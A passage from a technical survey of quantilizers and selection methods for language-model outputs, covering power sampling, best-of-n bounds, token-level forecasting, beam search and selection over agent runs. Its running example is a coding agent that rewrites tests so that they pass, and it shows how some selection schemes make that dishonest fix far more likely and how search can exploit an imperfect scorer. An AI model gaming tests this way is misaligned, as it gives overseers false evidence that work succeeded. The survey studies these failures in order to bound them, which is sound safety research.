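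The results are less consistent with stronger models. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that with Qwen3-8B, Karan and Du's sampler raised the score on a programming test from 48.1% to 53.5% but lowered the MATH500 score from 83.9% to 82.2%. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it did worse than ordinary sampling on most tests. These losses occurred partly because the sampler got stuck in plausible but wrong solutions. Earlier implementations could also shorten a draft but never lengthen it, which biased them toward short texts. A sampler that fixed the length problem and ran several linked chains at different powers reached 88.0% on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B. It targets the same power distribution, so the earlier losses probably came from poor sampling rather than the distribution itself.

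The extra work can also be done during training. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that sampling with sixteen candidates raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.8% to 79.2% on 250 MATH500 problems. They then trained the model on its own weighted answers, and it scored 78.4% with a single answer. So a system can write one token at a time and still get most of the benefit of sharpening whole messages, if its next-token probabilities reflect what tends to come after each token.

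### Why neither method is a quantilizer

None of these samplers measures whether an answer is correct. Tomihari and Sato prove that the power distribution is the best trade-off between a high average log-probability under the base model and a small KL divergence from it. This makes it a tilt of the base distribution, like the ones in the previous section, with the base model's log-probability as the score. Tomihari and Sato also show that sharpening improves any other measure of quality only to the extent that the measure correlates with log-probability, as it often does in math.

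For the agent with the failing program, an approach's probability and its utility are only loosely related. Sharpening the distribution over its six approaches at power 2 raises the expected utility from 4.91 to 5.25, while the quantilizer with q = 0.5 gets 7.22. Sharpening also lowers the probability of the real repair from 0.19 to 0.16, because it isn't the most common approach. Even extreme sharpening only raises the expected utility to 6, because the agent then patches the crashing line every time.

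The expected cost also falls, from 1.8 to 1.0, because rewriting the tests is rare and sharpening makes rare options rarer. But the calculation treats each approach as one option, while a language model can word the same approach in many ways, so the result doesn't show that likelihood is a safer guide than utility.

Suppose an idea has total probability P, divided evenly among m phrasings. Each phrasing has probability P/m, so at power α the idea's total weight is m(P/m)^α = P^α/m^(α−1). At power 2, an idea with probability 0.5 and 50 phrasings has a weight of 0.005, while an idea with probability 0.1 and a single phrasing has a weight of 0.01. The first idea is therefore half as likely as the second under the power distribution, although it is five times as likely under the base model.

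Now suppose the agent can rewrite the tests with one short, standard command, while each of the other five approaches has 1,000 equally likely wordings. At power 2, the probability of rewriting the tests rises from 1% to 31%. At power 4, which most of the experiments above used, it is 99.9%.

Temperature has the same problem when the phrasings differ at the first token, because it then acts on fifty tokens of probability 0.01 and one of 0.1. But if the first token settles which idea the message will express and the wording varies only afterwards, temperature acts on probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and favors the idea with fifty phrasings by 25 to 1. The result depends on where in the sentence the wordings diverge, which has nothing to do with the merits of either idea.

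A quantilizer that ranks whole messages by utility avoids this. If utility depends only on the idea, all fifty phrasings tie, and together they have 0.5 of the base probability, just as the idea would if it had only one phrasing.

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reports a real case of the phrasing problem. People often use a model on hard problems by drawing several solutions and choosing the most common answer. Yang, Sun and Ma drew eight solutions per problem and compared a plain vote with one that weighted each solution as the power distribution with power 4 would. For code, they used a measure of similarity between programs as the vote. Across three models and three tests, the weighting made results worse in seven of nine cases. The largest drop was from 34.1% to 15.7%, on competition math.

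Their explanation is that several moderately likely solutions often lead to the correct answer, and sharpening lets one very likely wrong solution outweigh them all. In one setting, the correct solutions' typical share of the probability rose from 0.433 to 0.464. But the probability of the most likely wrong answer rose even more, so the correct answer went from leading it by 0.132 to trailing it by 0.072.

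How far a given power moves the output from the base also depends on the base probabilities. With two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4, squaring makes the likelier one only 1.15 times as likely as before. But if one token has probability 0.01 and 9,900 others have 0.0001 each, squaring raises the first to 0.50, making it 50 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 never makes a token more than twice as likely in either case.

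Yang and colleagues noticed the same unevenness between problems. They replaced each solution's log-probability with its rank among the solutions to that problem, and capped the extra weight. In its ideal form, at their setting, the method makes no solution more than about 2.7 times as likely as it is under the base model. It beat the plain vote in five of the nine cases and never lost by more than about one point. Using ranks and limiting the ratio makes the method rather like a quantilizer, but it still ranks solutions by likelihood.

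### Scoring an unfinished text

To rank tokens by utility, a quantilizer must score unfinished text. The obvious choice is to forecast the finished text's utility, but the forecast depends on what will generate the rest.

Most work on scoring partial texts assumes that the base model will write the rest. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, defines the score of a partly written solution as the probability that its final answer will be correct, and learns it from a limited number of sampled continuations. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) also averages over the base model's continuations, and distinguishes this average from the value of the best possible continuation. The value of a quantilizer's continuations usually falls between that average and the best value.

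Suppose the agent can begin a message with "Patch", which leads to a utility of 6, or with "Investigate". After "Investigate", the base model finds the bug 30% of the time, for a utility of 9, and otherwise finds nothing useful, for a utility of 2. The forecast for "Investigate" is 4.1 if the base model continues, so "Patch" ranks first. But a quantilizer that keeps the best 30% at the next choice will always find the bug, which raises the forecast to 9 and puts "Investigate" first.

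In principle, one can calculate the quantilizer's own forecasts by working backwards from the last token, where the text is complete and the utility is known. Using these forecasts gives the quantilizer the highest expected utility of any chooser that obeys the 1/q limit at each token. Real texts have far too many continuations for this calculation, so a designer would have to train a forecaster on the quantilizer's output and retrain it as the better forecasts change that output.

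Forecasting its own continuations also makes a quantilizer more likely to begin a bad sequence of actions. In the three-message version of the dishonest fix, after opening the test file, the base model completes the fix only 4% of the time, while the quantilizer with q = 0.2 completes it 50% of the time. If the utility score rewards passing tests, opening the test file therefore gets little credit under a forecast based on the base model and much more under one based on the quantilizer.

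A token-by-token procedure can exactly reproduce a quantilizer over whole messages if it uses a different forecast. For any partial message, let V be the probability that the finished message will be in the top fraction q if the base model writes the rest. The procedure multiplies each possible next token's base probability by the V of the partial message with that token added. It then rescales these products to sum to 1 and draws the next token from the resulting distribution.

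In the two-token example, suppose the two best messages are ab and ba, whose base probabilities add up to q = 0.26. The base model ends up with one of them 10% of the time after a first token of a, and 50% of the time after b. The new probability of a is therefore 0.6 × 0.1/0.26 = 0.23, and that of b is 0.4 × 0.5/0.26 = 0.77. The first token then determines the second, so the procedure writes ab with probability 0.23 and ba with probability 0.77, their base probabilities divided by 0.26. If the forecasts of 10% and 50% are correct, they coordinate the tokens, so the limits no longer multiply into (1/q)^T.

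### How forecasting errors build up

Such forecasts are hard to learn, especially when q is small. If a partial text has a 1% chance of ending in the top group, 16 sampled continuations will all miss it 85% of the time, and the estimate will be zero.

Small errors can add up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with the letters a, b and c, which the base model writes with equal probability. A text is acceptable if it contains no c, so a correct procedure should choose a and b equally often. Suppose the forecaster overrates every text that ends in a by 10%. The procedure then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The largest difference this makes to the probability of any event is about 0.19 for texts of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 letters and 0.98 for 10,000 letters, where the output distribution barely overlaps with the intended one.

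In another example, the forecasts are correct but arrive one token late. Every candidate for the next token then gets the same score, because the forecast doesn't yet reflect that token, so the procedure imitates the base model.

Whether these errors weaken the safety guarantee depends on how the quantilizer uses the forecasts. If it ranks the next tokens and keeps the top fraction q each time, the limit of (1/q)^T holds however bad the forecasts are. Errors only make some of the selection ineffective or cause it to favor the wrong texts.

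The procedure that multiplies by V has a tighter limit, but forecast errors can push the ratio past it. If every forecast is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, each token can multiply the ratio by up to (1 + ε)², so the limit for a message of T tokens becomes (1 + ε)^(2T)/q. With 1% errors and q = 0.01, the limit rises from 100 to about 730 for 100 tokens, and to about 44 billion for 1,000 tokens.

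The limit still holds for inaccurate forecasts if they are consistent with one another, meaning that the forecast for each partial text equals the average of the forecasts one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The errors then cancel from one token to the next. The procedure may still favor the wrong messages, but no message becomes more than 1/V₀ times as likely as under the base model, where V₀ is the forecast before the first token. Rohatgi and colleagues similarly prove that consistent forecasts don't amplify errors over the length of a text. They also note that forecasts aren't necessarily consistent when the forecaster is trained in the usual way, by fitting its scores to sampled outcomes.

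The proposed remedy is to let the procedure delete tokens as well as add them. The weight for adding a token is its base probability times the forecast for the longer text, and the weight for deleting the last token is the forecast for the current text. If the forecast for a text is too high, the procedure enters that text too often but also backs out of it too often. If the scores of finished texts are exact and the other forecasts are off by at most a constant factor, the finished texts come out very nearly in the right proportions. The computation grows with at least the square of the text's length. In a test where a small model wrote test cases for Python functions, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92 to 70 but made no clear difference to the mix of types.

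Another remedy is to write many candidates in parallel and drop the ones with poor forecasts along the way. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the resulting error that is proportional to the text's length divided by the square root of the number of candidates, so a text twice as long needs four times as many candidates to keep the same limit. The paper also proves that, even if every forecast is within a factor of about 20 of the truth, no method of this kind can work with a fixed number of candidates as texts get longer, unless it uses later forecasts to decide which early texts to keep. The proven minimum number of candidates grows very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the length, so the known methods may be far from the best possible.

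When Golowich and colleagues asked a model to write short stories, worse forecasts led to larger errors in the output distribution, as the theory predicts. But on ten math problems, forecasts that were further from the truth often led to more correct answers. They suspect that exaggerated scores were better at weeding out wrong partial solutions, but also removed some right ones. That may be fine for someone who only wants a correct answer. But a designer who tunes a quantilizer's forecaster for correct answers could weaken the ratio bound without seeing any sign of it in the test results.

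## Selecting whole messages, and blocks in between

A designer can avoid scoring unfinished text by scoring only complete messages. The usual method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n independent messages from the base model and returns the one with the highest score.

### What best-of-n guarantees

Best-of-n can only return a message that appears among its n draws. Each draw produces a given message y with probability B(y), so the probability that y appears is at most n × B(y). Best-of-n therefore makes no message more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, and its expected cost is at most n times the base model's. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same guarantee. The argument doesn't use the score, so the bound holds even if the score is badly wrong.

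The bound is nearly tight for the best messages and loose for the rest. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the base scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that if no two messages tie, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. This is the probability that none of the n draws scores higher than y and at least one of them is y. For an improbable message, it is about n × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ times the message's base probability. With n = 4, a message near the top becomes almost 4 times as likely, one in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely, and one a fifth of the way up falls to about 3% of its base probability.

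The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, in natural logarithms. The derivation replaces each message with its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. If every message is improbable, the base's ranks are spread evenly over the scale. The highest of n such ranks has density n × vⁿ⁻¹ at rank v, and the average logarithm of that density is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had used it as if it were exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n draws rarely produce the same message twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to the family of Rényi divergences. The KL bound above is at one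 end of the family, and log n, the logarithm of the ratio bound n, is at the other.

Best-of-n selects less strictly than an exact quantilizer. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always returns a message from the top 1%, whereas best-of-100 returns one from outside it about 37% of the time, when all 100 draws miss it. A fresh draw from the base beats the quantilizer's message 0.5% of the time and best-of-100's message 1% of the time.

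So the quantilizer selects better for the same ratio bound, while best-of-n does better for the same KL divergence. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of at most 5.2 bits. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 5.2 bits has a q of about 0.027 and loses to a fresh draw 1.3% of the time. Which method is more efficient therefore depends on whether the designer wants to limit the average log ratio or the largest one.

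Sampling can also produce an exact quantilizer. In a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, the system draws messages one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a pass mark. The output follows the base distribution restricted to passing messages, so if a fraction q of messages pass, each passing message is 1/q times as likely as before. This takes 1/q draws on average, the same as best-of-n with n = 1/q, but the number varies. With q = 0.01, one returned message in a hundred takes more than about 460 draws.

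The designer also has to know where to set the pass mark. With a fixed mark, q varies by prompt and is smallest where good answers are rarest, so the system selects most strongly on the hardest prompts, perhaps without anyone noticing. Beirami and colleagues offer a check that uses the number of draws, M, each message took. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), taken as zero when M = 1, is averaged over many messages to estimate log(1/q). A cap on the number of draws is a simpler safeguard, since the ratio can't exceed the cap.

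### Messages and tokens at the same bound

We can compare selecting by message with selecting by token in the two-token model from the previous section, if its four messages have utilities 4 for ab, 3 for ba, 1 for aa and 0 for bb. One quantilizer selects among whole messages with q = 0.25. Another selects each of the two tokens with q = 0.5, ranking tokens by the expected utility of the message if the base model writes the rest. Both quantilizers, like best-of-4, can make a message at most 4 times as likely as under the base model.

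| Message | Utility | Base | Messages, q = 0.25 | Tokens, q = 0.5 each | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 4 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.219 |
| ba | 3 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.481 |
| aa | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.298 |
| bb | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Mean utility | | 1.38 | 3.24 | 2.72 | 2.62 |

No chooser with the same ratio bound on messages can have a higher expected utility than the message-level quantilizer. The other two both obey that bound, so neither can do better here. For any model and any utility score, if a message has at most T tokens, selecting whole messages with a fraction of q^T does at least as well as selecting each token with a fraction of q.

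The loss comes from the first token. Under the base, a message that starts with a usually becomes aa, so the expected utility is 1.3 after a and 1.5 after b. The token-level quantilizer therefore cuts the probability of a from 0.6 to 0.2, which removes most of its chances to produce ab. It gives ab a probability of 0.04, although the bound would have allowed 0.24, and gives the poor message aa a probability of 0.16. Forecasting its own continuations wouldn't help here, since the forecasts would be 1.6 after a and 3 after b, which gives the same ranking.

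Best-of-4 does worse than the token-level quantilizer because it leaves much of its allowance unused. Best-of-n first exceeds 3.24 at nine draws, when ab is about 7 times as likely as under the base.

Selecting tokens more strongly doesn't help either. A system that always takes the token with the best forecast writes ba every time, for a utility of 3. It gets less utility than the message-level quantilizer and also raises a message's probability by a larger factor, since it makes ba 5 times as likely as under the base. Rohatgi and colleagues make the same point more generally, with an example in which a method designed to maximize the score gets a lower score than one designed to sample, even with exact forecasts.

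### How selecting messages changes each token

A quantilizer over whole messages can also write token by token, using the forecast V from the previous section, which is the chance that a partial message will end up selected if the base model finishes it. It multiplies the base probability of each next token by

V(after the token) / V(before the token).

In the example, V starts at 0.25, which is q. It falls to 0.1 if the first token is a and rises to 0.475 if the first token is b. The second figure would be 0.5 if the quantilizer kept all of the probability of ba, but it keeps only 95%. So the quantilizer multiplies the probability of a by 0.4 and that of b by 1.9. If the first token is a, the second must be b, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 1, a factor of 10.

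Multiplying these factors along a message cancels every V except the first and last, because each of the others appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product is therefore V(finished message)/q, which is 1/q for a message that the quantilizer keeps whole. For ab, the product is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

A limit of 4 on each message therefore allows a tenfold increase in the probability of one token. Rohatgi and colleagues remark that the largest ratio for a token never exceeds the largest ratio for a whole message, but this example contradicts them. The guarantee still holds because the quantilizer has already made it less likely that a message begins with the token a.

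Very large increases in a token's probability are also rare. A token can become more than r times as likely only if V was below 1/r just before it, since V can't exceed 1. The quantilizer reaches such a history h with probability B(h) × V(h)/q, which is less than B(h)/(rq). Adding this up over the first such history in each message shows that the chance of a message containing such a token is below 1/(rq). With q = 0.01, fewer than one message in ten contains a token that became more than 1,000 times as likely.

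Most tokens hardly change V. When a proof uses induction, the word that introduced induction may have determined whether the proof would succeed, while the next fifty words mostly carry out the plan. Zhou and colleagues use a sampler that restarts where the model's uncertainty jumps, and they tested whether such jumps mark decisive choices. For each MATH500 problem, they generated one solution and picked five positions with large jumps and five with very small ones. They then regenerated the rest of the solution 16 times from each position, and concluded that the jumps are a useful sign of a decision.

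Uncertainty can still be a poor guide to V. A model may split its probability between two synonyms that make no difference to the outcome, or give fairly high probability to a token that ruins the message, as the two-token model does when it writes a second "a".

If only a few tokens determine the result, a uniform limit on every token leaves most of the permitted change unused. When a total ratio of 100 is divided evenly over 1,000 tokens, each token can become at most 1.0046 times as likely. A message-level quantilizer with the same total could make each of two decisive tokens ten times as likely and leave the other 998 almost unchanged.

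The formula for the token probabilities is exact, but computing them may be very hard. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that write one token at a time and remember only the text so far, as an ordinary language model does. Its main example uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The program must write f(x) followed by x, for a random x. A program that plans the whole text can pick x, compute f(x), and write both in order, but one that remembers only the text so far must write f(x) and then find a matching x, which means reversing f.

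The October 2026 paper proves that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient program of this kind ever gets within log₂ n bits of the right distribution in KL divergence, where n is the length of x. A little private memory doesn't help much, because a program with k bits of it can be replaced by one that has none and is roughly 2^k times as large.

This result concerns distributions in general, and it does not rule out a quantilizer with a moderate q whose base is a language model. At each token, the system can have the base model finish the message repeatedly until a draft qualifies, then keep that draft's next token and discard the rest of the draft. After a history h, this takes 1/V(h) drafts on average. The quantilizer reaches h with probability B(h) × V(h)/q, so the average over all histories is at most 1/q drafts per token.

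That could still take 100,000 drafts with q = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, whereas a system that keeps the first qualifying draft whole needs about 100. The kept draft serves as the private memory in Arnon and colleagues' model. Drawing whole messages also becomes infeasible when q is extremely small. For example, if the base model writes random bits and only a correct pair of f(x) and x qualifies, q is about 2^−n.

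### Selecting block by block

A designer can also select blocks of text, which are longer than a token but shorter than a message. Blockwise best-of-n draws n versions of the next block, scores each one together with the text before it, keeps the best, and moves on to the next block. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) introduced this method, which reached the same reward as best-of-n over whole responses with up to ten times fewer candidates.

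Best-of-4 generates about the same amount of text for any block size, but the limits on successive blocks multiply. The table shows this for a 1,000-token message.

| Block length | Number of choices | Tokens generated | Largest possible ratio | Limit on KL divergence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 2 | 4,000 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 4,000 | about 1 million | 9.2 |
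| 16 | 63 | about 4,000 | about 10^38 | 58 |

The last column follows from a theorem by Beirami and colleagues that the KL divergence is at most the average number of blocks times the limit for one choice. They also explain why blocks are efficient. Ten rounds of best-of-4 in effect search through 4^10 combinations, although the model writes only four messages' worth of text.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes why selecting whole messages is so much less efficient, using a simplified case in which the symbols are independent and the total score is the sum of their scores. A long text's total is usually close to its average, so drafts that are good throughout are very rare. Selecting each symbol separately avoids this problem because the good symbols don't all have to appear in the same draft.

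If a message has ten independent blocks, each with a bell-shaped score whose standard deviation is 1, best-of-4 on each block raises the total score by 10.3 on average. Best-of-4 on whole messages raises it by only 3.3, and matching the gain from blocks takes about 1,000 drafts. With that many drafts, the ratio bound for whole messages is 1,000, compared with about a million for the blocks. The KL limits are nearly the same, at 8.6 bits for whole messages and 9.2 for the blocks.

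When the score is a sum of independent parts, selecting by block requires about 1/250 as much text as selecting whole messages, and adds little KL divergence. The guarantee weakens almost entirely in its ratio bound, which covers very rare disasters. This kind of score favors blocks, though, and the score of real text is seldom a sum of independent parts. In the two-token model, for example, the best message began with the token that looked worse.

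*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) found a large advantage for blocks in practice. The system tried to raise the lowest of several rewards on 1,024 prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. With 16-token blocks and four candidates for each, it beat best-of-16 over whole responses of 256 tokens while generating about a quarter as much text. By the calculation above, the blocks allow a ratio of 4^16, or about 4 billion, compared with 16 for whole responses. The comparison measured reward, so it can't detect any harm from the extra freedom that the reward doesn't capture.

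### Evidence on step-by-step search

Experiments on math problems make such harm easier to see, because researchers select by an imperfect score and then check whether the answer is correct. The block is usually one step of a solution, and the scorer is often a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) set the pattern for these comparisons. It tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems, allowing up to 256 answers per problem. Best-of-n drew complete answers. Beam search drew the same number of first steps, kept the highest-scoring ones, wrote several continuations of each, and repeated this until the answers were complete. Both methods used the same process reward model.

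Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse. On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, beam search got worse as the budget increased, while best-of-n did not. Beam search did consistently better on the third and fourth levels, where the base model seldom finds the right answer on its own. Neither method made much progress on the fifth.

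In some of the failures, the search clearly exploited the scorer. It produced solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others that were only one or two steps long. A version that looked several steps ahead before scoring generally did worst for the compute it used, although its scores should have been more accurate.

The ratio bound may explain why the two methods diverge at the same budget. Best-of-256 makes an answer at most 256 times as likely. If beam search starts with 256 first steps and generates four continuations of each step it keeps, a ten-step answer can become up to 256 × 4⁹, or about 67 million, times as likely. Beam search can therefore reach a rare answer that the scorer wrongly rates highly at every step much more easily.

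*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports a similar comparison with a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the process reward model made for it. The table gives average accuracy over 23 sets of math problems. The last column, which isn't from the paper, is the ratio bound for a ten-step answer, calculated from the number of samples.

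| Method | Correct answers (%) | Ratio bound for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 whole answers, by the score at the last step | 72.7 | 8 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 partial answers, by cumulative score | 71.9 | 60 million |
| Beam search, keeping 4 partial answers, by latest score | 71.8 | 60 million |
| Best of 6 at each step | 71.6 | 60 million |
| Best of 20 at each step | 71.2 | 10 trillion |

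The difference between beam search and best-of-8 was not statistically significant. Choosing the single best continuation at each step was significantly worse than best-of-8, and raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 did not help. The step-by-step methods also generated much more text. At least one of the eight whole answers was correct 79.8% of the time, so the main limit was the scorer's ability to recognize a correct answer.

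The scorer was least reliable early in a solution, where step-by-step search depends on it most. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Step-by-step search uses the early scores to decide which solutions to abandon, whereas best-of-n can ignore them.

A better scorer can make step-by-step search worthwhile. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The search kept up to four partial answers and generated four continuations of each. Scoring with a process reward model raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen. When each model's own confidence was the score, Qwen's accuracy stayed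 flat, Mistral's fell by 3.9 points and Llama's by 5.4. The baseline was a single answer with no selection, so these results don't show whether best-of-n would have done better.

Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to noise in the score. With more wrong candidates, it is more likely that one of them gets a high score by luck. If a correct step is better than a wrong one by Δ, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, they put the largest useful number of candidates at 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²). This is fewer than 3 when Δ equals σ, and about 91 when Δ is 3σ.

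The formula marks the point where the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one. It doesn't show that search becomes worse than no search. In their model, every candidate has the same amount of noise and the correct one has a head start, so the highest score still picks it out more often than a random choice would. Noise alone can make search useless but can't make it harmful. For accuracy to drop below the baseline, the score has to favor some kinds of wrong step systematically, such as fluent but empty ones. (Llama's drop is also only about one and a half standard errors, so it may be partly chance.)

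For open-ended tasks, where no answer key exists, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a language model to score partial answers from 0 to 100 by how likely they were to become good complete ones. Best-of-n improved steadily with more samples. Beam search also improved as the number of continuations per step rose from 4 to 20. It usually beat a single unselected answer, but it did worse with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, mainly at the smaller budgets.

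Finer selection has done better in other studies. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), a model generated images token by token, and an automatic scorer guided the search. Choosing the best option at each token and beam search both needed much less computation than generating complete images and keeping the best. Beam search's lead over token-by-token choice grew as more computation was allowed. Zhou and colleagues found that rewriting a solution from its decision points beat best-of-n in most settings when both generated a similar amount of text, although their method favors likely solutions and uses no outside scorer.

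*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical case for finer search. It analyzes a beam search that ranks partial answers by likelihood and uses a reward model only on the finished ones. If the best answer needs ten tokens that each have probability 1/2, an average of one in 1,024 whole drafts will contain it, but a search that samples each token several times will easily find all ten. The paper proves that the number of samples per token must grow at least as fast as 1/p², where p is the probability of the right token, and that discarding rarely sampled tokens reduces this to roughly 1/p. In its experiments, the improved search did better than best-of-n on hard problems, and its performance declined less as the solutions got longer.

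The proof for the improved search makes the strong assumption that, at every length, the beginning of the best answer is clearly more likely than any other text of that length. The best answer's next token is then always the most likely one, so a model that wrote its most likely token each time would already produce the best answer. The paper shows that without this assumption, a search that keeps one partial answer can discard the best answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The theory therefore supports step-by-step search mainly where the base model already favors the best answer, but a quantilizer is most useful where the model doesn't.

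## Selecting trajectories and policies when the world responds

All the methods so far discard text before anyone acts on it, but an agent can't discard actions it has already taken. If it sends a customer five versions of an email, the customer receives all five, and if a run deletes a database, giving another run a higher score doesn't restore it.

Running n real trajectories also uses up the whole safety allowance before any selection takes place. If harms add up, n real runs have n times the expected harm of one. Best-of-n over drafts reaches that factor only in the worst case. After the first run, the agent no longer starts from the situation in which the designer judged the base safe, because earlier runs have changed it.

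### What a designer can still select

One option is to select among written plans. A plan is a message, so the methods for messages apply directly. But if the agent plans its repair before seeing the error, it has to guess the computer's reply. The plan can include steps for different replies, and it becomes more like a policy as it covers more of them. The base distribution then has to describe trusted people who write a plan and carry it out, and they may behave differently from people who decide as they go.

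A second option is to run the agent in copies of the environment. A coding agent can work in n separate copies of a project, and the user receives only one of the resulting edits. The best-of-n bound covers this case, including the computer's responses, because each copy produces any given run with its base probability. The copies must be isolated so that discarded runs have no effects.

Copies of the environment are often unavailable. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, point out that an agent working on a user's own computer has only that computer to run in, not n separate sandboxes. Returning to the middle of a run is even harder. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, explain that even Docker containers, the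 usual sandboxes for coding agents, can't reliably save and restore a state with programs running in the background. Replaying the earlier commands in a fresh container is slow and can lead to a different state because of timing and other sources of randomness. On the web, *WebOperator* (2025) replays an agent's earlier steps in a parallel browser tab and compares each page with a stored snapshot before continuing. This helps with navigation but can't reverse actions such as sending an email.

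The third option is to select among recorded runs and train a model to imitate the best ones. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that this is now a core part of how companies train language models, usually by keeping the correct answers. *TSR* (2026) searches at each turn to produce training runs for agents, and treats best-of-n over whole runs as the simplest case, which branches only at the start. The trained model then acts in the world with no further selection and needs no copies. But the ratio bound on the selected runs doesn't carry over to the model that imitates them.

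### Filtering runs by result also selects for luck

Suppose an agent has up to two attempts to restart a crashed service, and stops if the first one works. On each attempt, there is a 0.1 probability that the base takes a risky option, deleting the service's lock files, which works half the time. Otherwise it takes a safe option, a plain restart, which works 5% of the time.

Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, so a run succeeds with probability 1 − 0.905² = 0.181. If the designer keeps only the successful runs, each of them is 1/0.181 = 5.5 times as likely as before. This is the ratio bound of a quantilizer with q = 0.181.

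The designer now trains a policy on the successful runs. A perfect clone takes each action as often as the successful runs did after the same history. These runs took the risky option on 30.3% of first attempts and 52.6% of second attempts. Under the base, the sequence "risky, fail, risky" has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005. When the clone runs live, the sequence has probability 0.303 × 0.5 × 0.526 = 0.080, 15.9 times as high.

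The clone exceeds the bound of 5.5 because the filter changed the world's behavior as well as the agent's. A run that begins with a risky attempt has a 54.75% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 9.5% chance if that attempt fails. As a result, only 8.7% of risky first attempts in the successful runs failed, compared with half in the live world.

The factors that cancel along a message of text don't cancel when the world replies. The clone's ratio for "risky, fail, risky" is

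(0.5475/0.181) × (0.5/0.095) = 3.03 × 5.26 = 15.9.

The filtered runs have a third factor between these two, 0.095/0.5475 for the failure, which brings the product down to 2.8. The clone lacks this factor because the failure is the world's response, and the clone can copy only the agent's choices. After the failure, the clone in effect begins a new selection with q = 0.095.

The gap widens with more attempts. With three attempts, the base succeeds in 26% of runs, so the ratio bound on the filtered runs falls to 3.9. But the live clone makes three risky attempts in a row 36 times as often as the base does. If repeated risky attempts cause the serious harm, a designer who checked only the selected runs would badly underestimate that harm.

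### What research on lucky runs has found

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, ran into this problem with methods that imitate runs with good results. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three options, each taken in a third of the recorded runs. One option always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the runs that received 1 took this gamble, so a policy cloned from them gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because selecting the runs that received 1 always leaves out the losing gambles.

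"You Can't Count on Luck" proves that imitation can reliably achieve a chosen result only if selecting for that result leaves the world's probabilities unchanged. Its remedy is to sort runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict the world's next reply, then label each run with its group's average result. A lucky run therefore gets no more credit than an unlucky one that behaved the same way. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised performance from about 0 to 1 on the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

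Removing the luck is difficult. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) warns that a learned summary of a run's future can still contain random information that the policy can't reliably reproduce. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) concludes that imitating high-scoring runs is promising mainly when the world is deterministic and the recorded behavior is good.

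Writing text is deterministic in this sense, since each chosen token is added to the history. Russo shows that a perfect clone of successful texts reproduces their distribution exactly, while in a random world it imitates the actions but "cannot re-create the luck." Much of what an agent's computer returns is fixed, but facts the agent can't see have the same effect as chance. For example, deleting the lock files may work every time on one machine and never on another, and a clone that learned to delete them on the first machine will also do so on the second.

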